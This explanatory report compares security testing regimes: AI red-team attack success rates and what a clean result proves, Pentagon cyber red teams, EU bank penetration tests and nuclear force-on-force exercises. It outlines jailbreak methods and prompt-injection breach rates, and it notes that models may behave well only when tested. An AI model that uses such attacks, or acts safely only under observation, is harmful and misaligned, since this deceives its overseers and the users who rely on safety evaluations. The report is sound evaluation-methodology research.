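Cheap attacks also strengthen the NCSC's case for raising baselines, because a small firm once too obscure to attract a capable attacker may now be worth a $50 attempt. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the AISI result.

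A regulator could combine the two methods by making a standard automated test part of the baseline. Every organisation would face the same agent, with the same starting access and number of runs, and the regulator could compare the results much as the Pentagon compares suppliers' scores. The regulator would have to replace the agent often, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol could never enter one network that its successors entered every time. Each replacement would make results hard to compare with the previous year's, unless the regulator ran the old and new agents side by side for a while.

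## Red-team scores for AI models: what a clean result proves

A penetration tester can usually prove success by showing a stolen password or a copied file. Success is harder to prove for red teams that attack an AI model's behaviour, because someone has to judge whether each answer was harmful. Red teams usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Developers publish these rates, ideally zero, as evidence that a new model is safe to release.

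*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes other differences. A flaw in ordinary software tends to come from one isolated mistake, and a small change to the code often fixes it. A model can fail in ways its makers did not expect and cannot explain, and many known weaknesses have no complete fix. Much of network practice still applies. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to choose a realistic attacker to imitate, agree on written rules of engagement, keep logs, and report flaws to everyone affected. They also want red teams to test the whole product, because an attacker who cannot trick the model may attack the software around it.

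Models are easier to retest than networks because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and attack it again, but repeating the same attack can give different results. In an experiment from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), researchers ran one automated attack three times on the same undefended model, changing only the random seed, which determines a program's random choices. The lists of harmful requests that got through agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.62. Grading identical answers twice gave a correlation of 0.93, so most of the variation came from the attack, not the grading.

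Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that risks may still be high when a red team finds none, because bugs often escape teams with limited access or resources. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, provided guidance for the report. It also cites research questioning whether red-teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results. The outcome can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use.

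### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and must do so accurately. They show that well-known studies fail one condition or the other.

One of their examples is an earlier comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's safety training. Both targeted the same Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, scored 89%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, scored 31%. But the researchers had collected 392 answers to each harmful request for Generation Exploitation (eight at each of 49 settings), and counted a success if the most harmful-looking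 one was harmful. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient they had collected one answer. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is:

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without a jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times at a setting that made the answers very random. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as harmful. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had an 88% success rate on that model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

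Some of the 160 requests, such as a question about using adult dating apps, were not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the "political activities" category. A model that answers harmless requests gets a worse safety score for being useful.

The judge is usually another program, and its mistakes can make two equally safe models score differently. Suppose that models A and B each give harmful answers half the time, and that the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. With model A, it catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so A's measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. With model B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so B's measured rate is 60%, which is 14 points higher only because of the judge's errors.

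*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges from published research on the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models. The measured attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3, while another made Llama 3 look more vulnerable, largely because it counted refusals that mentioned bombs as successes. One of the researchers labelled every answer and found little difference between the models (4.2% and 5.0%). Because the labeller worked on the study, these labels are more a reference point than the truth. The judges agreed unanimously on 928 answers, but their disagreement over the other 112 matters a great deal because the researcher counted only 48 successes.

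Developers' own reports have the same problem. Many cover tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an AI agent that reads it. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, which compared the developers' safety documents, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings and broke some results down by number of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 in one setting, and Google published no score for Gemini 3. A buyer cannot make even the rough comparison between these three that the Pentagon makes between its suppliers.

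One model's scores can vary widely between test environments, so a developer could truthfully publish only a clean result. VentureBeat reports that injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

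### How instructions change the results

Someone also has to tell the red team what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and some didn't specify what would count as harmful.

To find out whether such differences matter, the researchers took five real sets of instructions from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, and the most detailed asked how to make the poison ricin. The same AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models. Of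 the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

| What the instructions contained | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| A definition of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Description of the risk | 18.3% broad, 16.1% narrower, 17.3% one specific harm |

The researchers controlled only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The presence of examples and definitions depended on the original texts, so differences linked to them may partly reflect something else about the five texts. Some effects were larger than the averages. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time under the broad description and 5.3% under the most specific one. Naming ricin and similar dangers apparently triggered refusals that vaguer requests avoided.

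Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of model by 1.31. From the overall success rate of about 17%, an increase of that size would bring the rate to roughly 20% for the kind of harm and 21% for the model. The choice of what to look for mattered almost as much as the choice of model. The comparison is imprecise because it covers only three kinds of harm and five models. The testers were also programs, so the effect on human red teams could be larger or smaller. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a frontier model as the attacker or the target.

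These effects are moderate, and none would give a dangerous model a clean record, but they are large enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. A developer that writes its red team's instructions also has some influence over the score, much as a client influences a penetration test by negotiating its scope.

### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

A red team may still find nothing after a regulator has settled all of this. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much that result should change anyone's mind. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that could have a commercial interest in how buyers regard security tests. But the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can check it.

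The calculation compares two possibilities. An unsafe system fails each trial with probability p₁, and an acceptably safe one fails with the lower probability p₀. The chance that the unsafe system gets through one trial is 1 − p₁, and the chance that it gets through n independent trials is that number multiplied by itself n times. The same goes for the safe system. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

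[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the clean result is no evidence, and a ratio near zero means it is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a widely used public test set, contains 520 harmful requests. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 trials and a safe one does so once in 2,000, the ratio of their chances of passing a test of that size is (0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.77. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was unsafe should still put the chance at 44% after a perfect score. The result is weak evidence partly because the two failure rates are close together. Kaur chose them because safety reports most often claim to have halved the failure rate. But even if the safe model never failed, the ratio would only fall to 0.59, because the unsafe model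 would still pass the whole test 59% of the time.

The same formula can also strongly favour red-teaming. Suppose a skilled team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. If it attacks a system once and fails, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11, and a 50% belief that the system is unsafe falls to 10%. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. A fixed list of requests would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence about the one-in-1,000 failure.

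| Test with a clean result | Unsafe systems that fail a trial | Safe systems that fail a trial | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the system is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 requests, rare harm | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 520 requests, more common harm | 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| One campaign that tells systems apart | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
| One campaign that breaks almost everything | 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% |

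The bottom two rows have the same success rate against unsafe systems, but a clean result is far more informative in one than in the other. When a team that breaks nearly every system, safe or not, fails to break one, it probably just had bad luck. Kaur's argument therefore counts against tests that poorly distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, including some with high success rates, but not against red-teaming in general. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and Kaur does not claim that any real red team achieves them.

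A tester who cannot break anything is at the other extreme. GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated failures on the UK institute's protected practice network probably had a ratio close to 1.

The same arithmetic applies to audits. Cyber Essentials, the British certification scheme, fails only 1.1% of applicants. If a tenth of applicants were insecure when they applied, the assessors could have failed at most 11% of those, so the likelihood ratio of a pass would be at least 0.89. A certificate could therefore be even weaker evidence of security than the 520 requests, and its value would have to come mainly from the repairs that applicants make before they submit.

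The rarer the harm, the more clean trials a developer needs. Again assuming that the safe model fails half as often, Kaur calculates that cutting the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of ten takes 458 clean trials if the unsafe model fails once in 100, 4,602 if it fails once in 1,000, and about 460,000 if it fails once in 100,000. Existing public tests are therefore large enough for common harms but far too small for very rare ones, which may include the catastrophic ones.

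One failure is also weak evidence that a model fails often. An unsafe model that fails once in 100 trials should fail about five times in 520, so a single failure would favour the hypothesis that the model is safer. A failure that testers can reproduce does show that the model can produce the forbidden output.

### Trials that are not independent

The formula assumes that the trials are roughly independent, but they often are not. Test sets tend to contain many variations on a few ideas, so a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. By a standard approximation, 520 requests in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The clean result in the second row of the table would then cut the odds by a factor of about 4 instead of 14.

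The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 show the same problem from the attacker's side. A single attempt through the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. If attempts had been independent, 12 would have been enough for a 90% chance of success, and 200 would have made success almost certain. The actual figure after 200 was 78.6%, probably because some test scenarios were much harder to breach than others. An attack repeated 200 times on one hard scenario therefore shouldn't be counted as 200 separate tests.

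When a human team adapts as it goes, Kaur counts its entire campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. A new trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. Counting every attempt separately would make a clean result look much stronger than it is.

The failure rates are also hard to estimate. To estimate p₁, a developer can run the same campaign against a model it knows to be unsafe, as a laboratory checks a medical test on patients known to have the disease. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the results. Estimating p₀ is harder because somebody must first decide which models are acceptably safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests could produce a clean result even against a team that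 would have broken the known-unsafe model.

A developer can still report an upper limit without knowing either rate. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.3%, or about one in 44. That limit is useful, but it would be a poor guarantee for an agent that visits thousands of hostile pages. It also applies only to attacks like those in the test, and different attacks could succeed more often.

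### What a regulator could require

A regulator could fix much of this by controlling how developers test and what they record:

- Fixed scope. Every developer tests the version it will release, with the same safeguards switched on, in the same settings, against the same list of forbidden results. One judge scores all the answers, and people check a sample from each model.
- Recorded effort. The report gives the number of attempts per goal, the hours and computing cost, the testers' experience and their instructions. It also gives exact counts of trials and failures. Kaur found both for only one result in nine documents that leading developers published between 2023 and 2025.
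- Stated access. The report explains whether testers could see the model's inner workings, turn off its safeguards or give it tools. A clean result from outsiders using an ordinary chat window is weaker than one from people with full access.
- Repeated runs. Testers start afresh several times and report every run. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), the number of findings from an automated attack varied between 0 and 16 depending on the random seed, and averages settled after three or four runs. That is a minimum, since the estimate comes from one ordering of five seeds.
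- A known comparison. The same team, with the same budget, attacks a model known to be unsafe and one that the regulator already accepts.

Little of this is new. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposed that organisers state the model version, the threat they are imitating and the testers' access, and ask whether anyone could reproduce the exercise. Most of it would also cost developers little, because they already have the records. The exceptions are the repeated runs and the comparison models, which could multiply the cost of a campaign run by human experts. A regulator might reserve those for the most serious harms and rely on automated attacks for the rest.

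Publishing the exact instructions could help real attackers. Feffer and colleagues suggest that developers describe the instructions in general terms when that is a danger. A regulator could still read the originals in confidence.

A fixed test also gives developers something to train for, so scores may improve faster than safety. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test material secret. Even then, a standard test can only measure the failures its designers thought of. Microsoft's red team warns in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking." A regulator would therefore still want some testers who work without a fixed list, and would use their findings to repair models rather than rank them.

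An auditor could check most of these requirements without knowing how to attack models. They could use the logs to check whether the developer tested the right version, ran the campaign five times and reported all five runs. In that sense the requirements are controls, and a regulator that wants comparable red-team results would need a compliance baseline for the red-teaming itself.

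## The Pentagon's cyber testers: narrow scope and scarce staff

The US military has paid people to attack its own networks for more than 20 years, long enough to show how well adversarial testing works in practice. The armed services run certified cyber red teams. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether the testing is good enough and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after weapons issued to troops, such as the M16 rifle, had failed in combat.

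DOT&E mostly relies on others to carry out attacks. Military test organisations attack new weapons during development, while DOT&E approves the test plans for the programmes it oversees and reports on the results. Once equipment is in service, DOT&E pays red teams to attack military networks during major exercises. Each weapon programme must also apply a set of security controls, and an official must accept the remaining risk before the weapon goes into use. The Pentagon therefore combines a compliance baseline with adversarial testing, at least on paper.

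### What the paperwork had missed

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) examined reports on weapons that the military tested between 2012 and 2017, while still in development. In nearly all the major programmes, testers found flaws serious enough to threaten the mission. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams could look up default passwords on the internet because nobody had changed them when installing commercial software.

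Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, and pointed to the controls they had applied. Relying on those controls could mislead them. One system, for example, applied a standard control by limiting each user to the functions their job required. But its internal communications were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. An auditor who checked only the access rules would probably have passed the system.

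Officials GAO interviewed called controls "necessary, but not sufficient" and considered penetration tests a better indicator of security than compliance documents. The test reports support this view. A hands-on audit could have found the default passwords and the unencrypted traffic, but probably not how operators behaved. One team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway. In another test, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

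GAO did not compare these weapons with similar ones that lacked controls, so its findings cannot show how much the controls helped. They do show that requirements and tests depend on each other. Until about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid cyber tests by arguing that their weapons had no security requirements, so there was nothing to evaluate. Testers found it hard to insist on tests without such requirements, and the military carried out fewer of them in those years. The Pentagon then extended its security policies to weapons, and in 2017 it made cybersecurity a requirement for every programme.

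The same review contains evidence against uniform baselines. Officials in one programme were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but testing a patch fully could take months, because a faulty update is far more dangerous in a missile than in an email server. Several officials said the Pentagon had designed its controls for office computers. Coglianese and Lazer would expect one prescribed method to work badly here, because the systems differ too much.

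### Where testers could not go

The tests that GAO reviewed were easier to withstand than a serious attack would be.

| Limit | In the tests | For a determined attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually days or weeks, and 41 hours in one case | Months or years |
| Tools | Mostly basic to moderate techniques | Custom tools and detailed knowledge of the target |
| Targets | Some teams could not attack a contractor's corporate network or use classified networks, and most left out industrial control systems | Anything within reach |

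With so little time, testers did not try to find every flaw, and GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knew about only a fraction of them. Some programme officials, by contrast, complained that testers received more information than an enemy would have. The testers answered that real attackers do not face their deadlines or budget limits. Extra information can reasonably make up for a lack of time, but it does not help with a network that testers are not allowed to test.

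DOT&E has since made some tests longer. *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a chapter of DOT&E's fiscal 2023 report, describes an operation in which three red teams spent about six months probing military networks before handing their access to the teams playing the enemy in two exercises. An ordinary exercise or test lasts one or two weeks. The longer operations find subtler flaws and give defenders practice against an intruder who has had time to hide.

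Access has been harder to fix. In the same chapter, DOT&E reported that the Pentagon was moving classified data to commercial clouds that it had not been able to test independently because it had limited access to the providers' infrastructure. One set of cloud contracts already required such tests, but DOT&E still listed cloud testing as a challenge the following year.

More recently, in February 2025, the Air Force tested a site that had a newer version of the software commanders use to plan and direct air operations. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the testers could not collect usable data on the newer version because of operational constraints, decisions by system administrators and poor support from the programme office. They had met the same problem the year before. In the same report, DOT&E rated the tests of 16 systems adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate,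 across all kinds of testing, not only cyber. The limitations it found included networks that were off limits to cyber testers.

Auditors can examine some systems that testers cannot safely attack. Reading a configuration file does not risk crashing a weapon, but one team in GAO's review had to stop for safety reasons after merely scanning a system. In an extreme case, DOT&E reported in 2023 that the networks that control nuclear forces lacked the capacity to support operations and testing at the same time. DOT&E was paying for a virtual copy of some older systems so that red teams could attack the copy. Until such copies exist, checks on controls may be the main regular assurance for systems that must never go down, though they would miss much of what an attack would reveal.

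### Flaws that outlast the report

In one test that GAO reviewed, the programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the new team used the old flaws to take control. Officials said they had identified a solution, but that a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place. Another team exploited ten flaws that earlier testers had reported.

In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) published a follow-up audit of how military organisations had responded to red-team findings. It recommended that US Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, rank its unrepaired flaws by risk, fix the most dangerous immediately, and put any it could not fix at once into a plan approved by the command. The recommendation was still officially open in June 2026. That status may lag behind the repairs, but it is not reassuring. The proposed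 remedy is also close to a compliance control, because it is a written list that somebody has to approve and an auditor can check.

Many audit findings go unfixed too. The DoD inspector general's yearly summary of cybersecurity audits listed 656 recommendations, of which 459, or 70%, were still open in August 2020, including some from 2011. This figure is not comparable with GAO's one in 20, because GAO's came from a single weapon and some of the 656 recommendations were recent. But nothing here suggests that officials act on audits more reliably than on tests.

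Repeat assessments seem to help. DOT&E reported in 2023 that commands almost always did better in later assessments, and that several had become quicker at detecting and stopping red teams. The office was judging its own programme, but the claim is plausible because staff who expect the red teams to return have a reason to fix the weaknesses those teams found. US Cyber Command is one exception. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E repeated advice it had given the command in both previous years, and it still had too little data to judge whether the command's own system for cyber operations could withstand an attack.

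Repeat visits require enough testers, and the Pentagon was short of them well before it began cutting staff. The 2020 audit recommended working out how many red teams the department needed to meet current and future requests, and setting common standards for their training and tools. Those recommendations were also open in June 2026, although DOT&E lists a separate, congressionally ordered review of red teams as complete. By 2023 the teams had lost many of their most experienced operators, partly because private companies paid more, and DOT&E expected rebuilding to take many years. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E again asked for more red teams and full staffing of existing ones.

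Automation might relieve the shortage faster than hiring would. DOT&E started looking for tools to automate routine red-team work in 2023, and AI agents have improved greatly since then. The agents would still need permission to enter the networks that human testers were not allowed to enter.

### A memo that cut 96 posts

On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the posts had been filled. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work the law did not require, and estimated savings of $300 million a year. His order also ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

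GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number of weapon programmes on DOT&E's oversight list then fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. The remaining staff said that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because work had stopped at the contractor that managed the database.

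The drop of 92 programmes overstates how much the staff cuts reduced oversight. Some programmes had finished testing, some had been cancelled, and DOT&E had merged others into single entries. DOT&E also decided that others no longer needed its attention, and it is hard to know how far the lack of staff influenced those decisions. Military Times points out that GAO found a greater risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. GAO also acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes.

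Cyber testing fared better than the rest of the office. DOT&E's cyber assessment unit fell from ten posts to five, then returned to nine by January 2026, when the whole office had recovered to only 45. The red teams belong mainly to the armed services, so the memo did not abolish them. The larger danger may be in weapons the office never examines. The Pentagon has a faster route for developing new weapons. In February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes using that route, according to GAO findings quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) and other members of Congress. Staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some testing.

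The public has also lost easy access to the results. According to the watchdog group POGO, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports on 30 July 2026. The Pentagon called this a security measure. In mid-August the files were still online for anyone who knew their addresses. If the office stops publishing, outsiders will find it harder to compare one year with the next.

### Whether audits are safer from cuts

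Audits can be stopped just as quickly, as the suspension of the Pentagon's contractor audits showed. DoD OIG's *Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) would have checked whether weapon programmes had fixed the flaws found in cyber tests, but the inspector general apparently terminated it that January.

A system's own staff can follow most of a baseline even when nobody is checking. The contractors' security requirements stayed in force, and an administrator can keep installing patches whether or not an auditor is coming. The law also still requires DOT&E to assess major weapons, and Congress has since told the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, but nobody can carry out those assessments without skilled testers.

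This advantage is modest, because people may stop following a rule that nobody checks. The contractors' inflated scores suggest that some would. A government worried about sudden cuts would do better to protect the budgets of both its auditors and its testers than to assume that either method will keep working without funding.

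## Banks and nuclear plants: regimes that combine rules with mock attacks

The Pentagon's testers could lose their budget through a single memo, and system owners could refuse them access. Two other regimes require mock attacks by law. In the European Union, financial regulators can order a large bank to undergo a simulated cyberattack lasting at least 12 weeks. In the United States, every operating nuclear power plant faces a mock armed assault at least once every three years. Both regimes are hybrids, because the same organisations must also follow detailed security rules.

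### One test at a European bank

The European law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025. According to *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA Is Now in Effect*, a guide by the certification company TRECCERT, it aims to ensure that all financial firms can withstand and recover from computer failures and attacks. Nearly all of them must follow rules on managing computer risk and run basic tests. Selected firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, a red-team exercise that the firm's defenders don't know about, normally every three years.

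*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the technical standard for these tests. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a more detailed handbook. The ECB told the banks it supervises that the law takes precedence where the two conflict.

The ECB chooses which of the most significant banks to test, and national authorities choose the other firms, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* explains. The default list includes banks that regulators class as systemically important, clearing houses, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the biggest insurers and trading venues. The authority can release a firm whose risks do not justify a test, or add an unlisted one. It also considers how mature the firm's security is, since a bank that still uses default passwords would learn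 little from a 12-week simulation of an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

Once the authority notifies a bank, the test goes through these stages.

| Stage | What the bank or its testers produce | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Project plan, name of the test's leader, code name | Within 3 months of the notice |
| Scope | List of critical functions to attack, with the board's approval | Within 6 months of the notice |
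| Threat intelligence | Report on likely attackers, with at least three scenarios | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack | Weekly progress reports | At least 12 weeks |
| Review | Testers' report, then the defenders' report and a replay of the attack | Within 4 and 10 weeks of the attack's end |
| Repair | Summary of findings and a repair plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority accepting both reports |

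A small group of the bank's own staff, called the control team, manages the test and keeps it secret from almost everyone else. The European Commission explains that defenders who expect an attack are more alert than usual, which changes the result. An outside intelligence company studies the bank and its likely attackers and proposes scenarios, from which the control team's leader picks at least three. One may be speculative, which is useful if attackers' tools are likely to change before the next test.

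The testers then attack the live systems that customers use. If, for example, they have failed after a month to trick any employee into giving up a password, the control team can give them a leg-up, such as an ordinary employee's login, so that they can spend the remaining weeks finding out what an intruder could reach. This makes the exercise less realistic, and the authority has to agree to it. The Commission justifies it on the grounds that testers work within limits of time, money, ethics and law, and the Pentagon's testers made a similar argument.

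After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The defenders write their own account, and both sides replay the attack step by step. They also work together on weaknesses found during the test and on anything the testers did not manage to try.

A bank that used all the time allowed, and spent four weeks on intelligence work and 12 on the attack, would need about 60 weeks, plus the authority's approval time. The attack alone lasts longer than most of the weapon tests GAO reviewed.

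The ECB gives cost as one reason for the three-year interval. Under the staffing rules, an outside red team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each. If all three worked full time for 12 weeks at an illustrative €1,000 a day each, they would cost €180,000. The bank would also have to pay the intelligence company and its own control team. A systemically important bank can afford that, but the small British firms that use Cyber Essentials cannot.

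### An attestation without a grade

The ECB describes a TIBER-EU test as a way for a bank to learn its strengths and weaknesses, with no pass or fail result. The Commission also strongly encourages authorities that have enough staff and expertise to use different officials to manage a test and to supervise the bank during it.

Grading these tests would also create practical problems. If testers needed a leg-up to get past the bank's outer defences, it is hard to score their reaching the payment system. Banks face different scenarios on different systems, so their grades would not be comparable. The bank also proposes the scope and hires the testers, so if it expected a grade, it would have good reason to choose an easy target and an undemanding team.

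At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test properly, whereas Pentagon suppliers sign their own attestations. The Commission explains that authorities can do this because they take part in every phase and see whether the bank follows the rules. It also warns that a bank may lose its attestation through a breach of confidentiality or unethical conduct. An investor would be wrong to read the attestation as proof of strong security, because a bank could receive one even after losing control of its payment system within a week, or be refused one after repelling every attack if somebody had warned the defenders.

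The test is not graded, but the bank has to act on the results. For every finding, its repair plan must give the cause, the proposed fix, an expected completion date, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing. The plan resembles the approved list of repairs that the Pentagon's inspector general wanted from US Southern Command. The bank's supervisors receive the plan and can follow it up. But the bank proposes its own dates, and the technical standard does not require the testers to return to confirm the repairs.

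Authorities in different countries can recognise each other's tests because all follow the same procedure. For a bank that operates in several member states, the home authority normally leads the test. It decides which other authorities to involve, and they have 20 working days to ask to observe or assign their own test manager. Observers receive the scope, the summary of findings, the repair plan and the attestation, so they have little reason to order a second test. An ECB centre also checks that national versions of TIBER-EU are compatible.

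This shared procedure is in effect a compliance baseline for red-teaming. It sets minimums for the testers' experience, the number of scenarios and the length of the attack. This makes the tests similar enough for one regulator to trust another's, though it doesn't remove the variation between testers that Lin and colleagues found.

It also helps testers get access, which the Pentagon's testers often lacked. Firms that share an outside technology supplier can pool their tests, and at least one scenario in a pooled test must include the supplier's systems.

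The design's main weakness is that the bank chooses and pays its testers. The authority can block an unsuitable team, and must approve the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan. A bank may sometimes use its own employees as testers, but it must hire outsiders for at least every third test. These safeguards are stronger than those of an ordinary penetration test, but they depend on regulators skilled enough to recognise a test that was too easy. The Commission expects skilled people to be scarce, since it lets firms hire less experienced testers in exceptional circumstances.

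### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each nuclear plant to withstand a "design basis threat", a defined set of attackers with particular equipment and tactics. Its rules also prescribe much of the defence, including at least ten armed responders, a minimum level of outdoor lighting and clear zones beside the plant's barriers. Until this year, inspectors checked compliance through 11 procedures, which covered areas such as guards' training, drug testing and cybersecurity and took about 287 hours a year at each plant.

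The force-on-force exercise tests the whole defence at once. NRC staff describe how it has worked in a background paper to the agency's commissioners. Inspectors spend a week at the plant, touring the site and working through possible attacks on a model of it. They choose a target set, which is a minimum combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. A mock attacking force prepares its mission and, two weeks later, tries to reach and "destroy" everything in the set while the defenders try to stop it. Both sides use laser equipment and blank rounds, and a second group of guards keeps protecting the plant.

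According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, the agency ran 33 exercises in 2025, including some at a nuclear fuel facility, and cancelled three. The defence was effective in 30. In one exercise the attackers destroyed only part of the target set, and in the other two the defence failed. From 2018 to 2025 the defence failed in eight exercises, never more than two in a year.

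After a poor result, the plant adds temporary protection where necessary and then works on a permanent fix. The NRC also rates the failure on a four-colour scale from green, the mildest, to red. More serious ratings bring extra inspections, and a plant with enough serious findings could face an order to shut down. All eight ineffective exercises received green, which requires no further action from the NRC once the plant has fixed the problem. That seems lenient for simulated attacks that, if real, could have led to a meltdown. It is partly defensible because the exercises may have failed for artificial reasons, and the plants had to fix the weaknesses whatever the colour.

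The public learns these totals but not which plants lost to the mock attackers, because the NRC does not want to tell real attackers where the weaknesses are. Withholding the names is reasonable while a weakness remains but harder to justify years after the plant has fixed it. It also prevents people who live near a plant from judging its record.

The 91% success rate comes from mock attacks that the plant knows are coming. Some of its staff see the plan beforehand because they have to prepare the referees' instructions, and the plant can object to anything it considers unrealistic. A surprise attack would be dangerous at a site with armed guards, so the NRC can't simply copy the European approach. But because of the advance notice, its exercises are a better test of how guards fight than of how alert they are on an ordinary night.

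The artificial conditions can also put defenders at a disadvantage, since pauses and simulated explosions may make a competent team look bad. But NRC staff say the exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in security plans and other documents. For example, observers have advised plants on how guards should move and identify targets to avoid shooting each other.

### From running the exercises to watching them

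The NRC's role in these exercises is shrinking. Its inspectors led three at each plant in every three-year cycle until 2014, and then two. Since January 2026, they have led only one and observed another run by the plant. After 2028, the NRC plans to lead none and observe a single exercise run by the plant.

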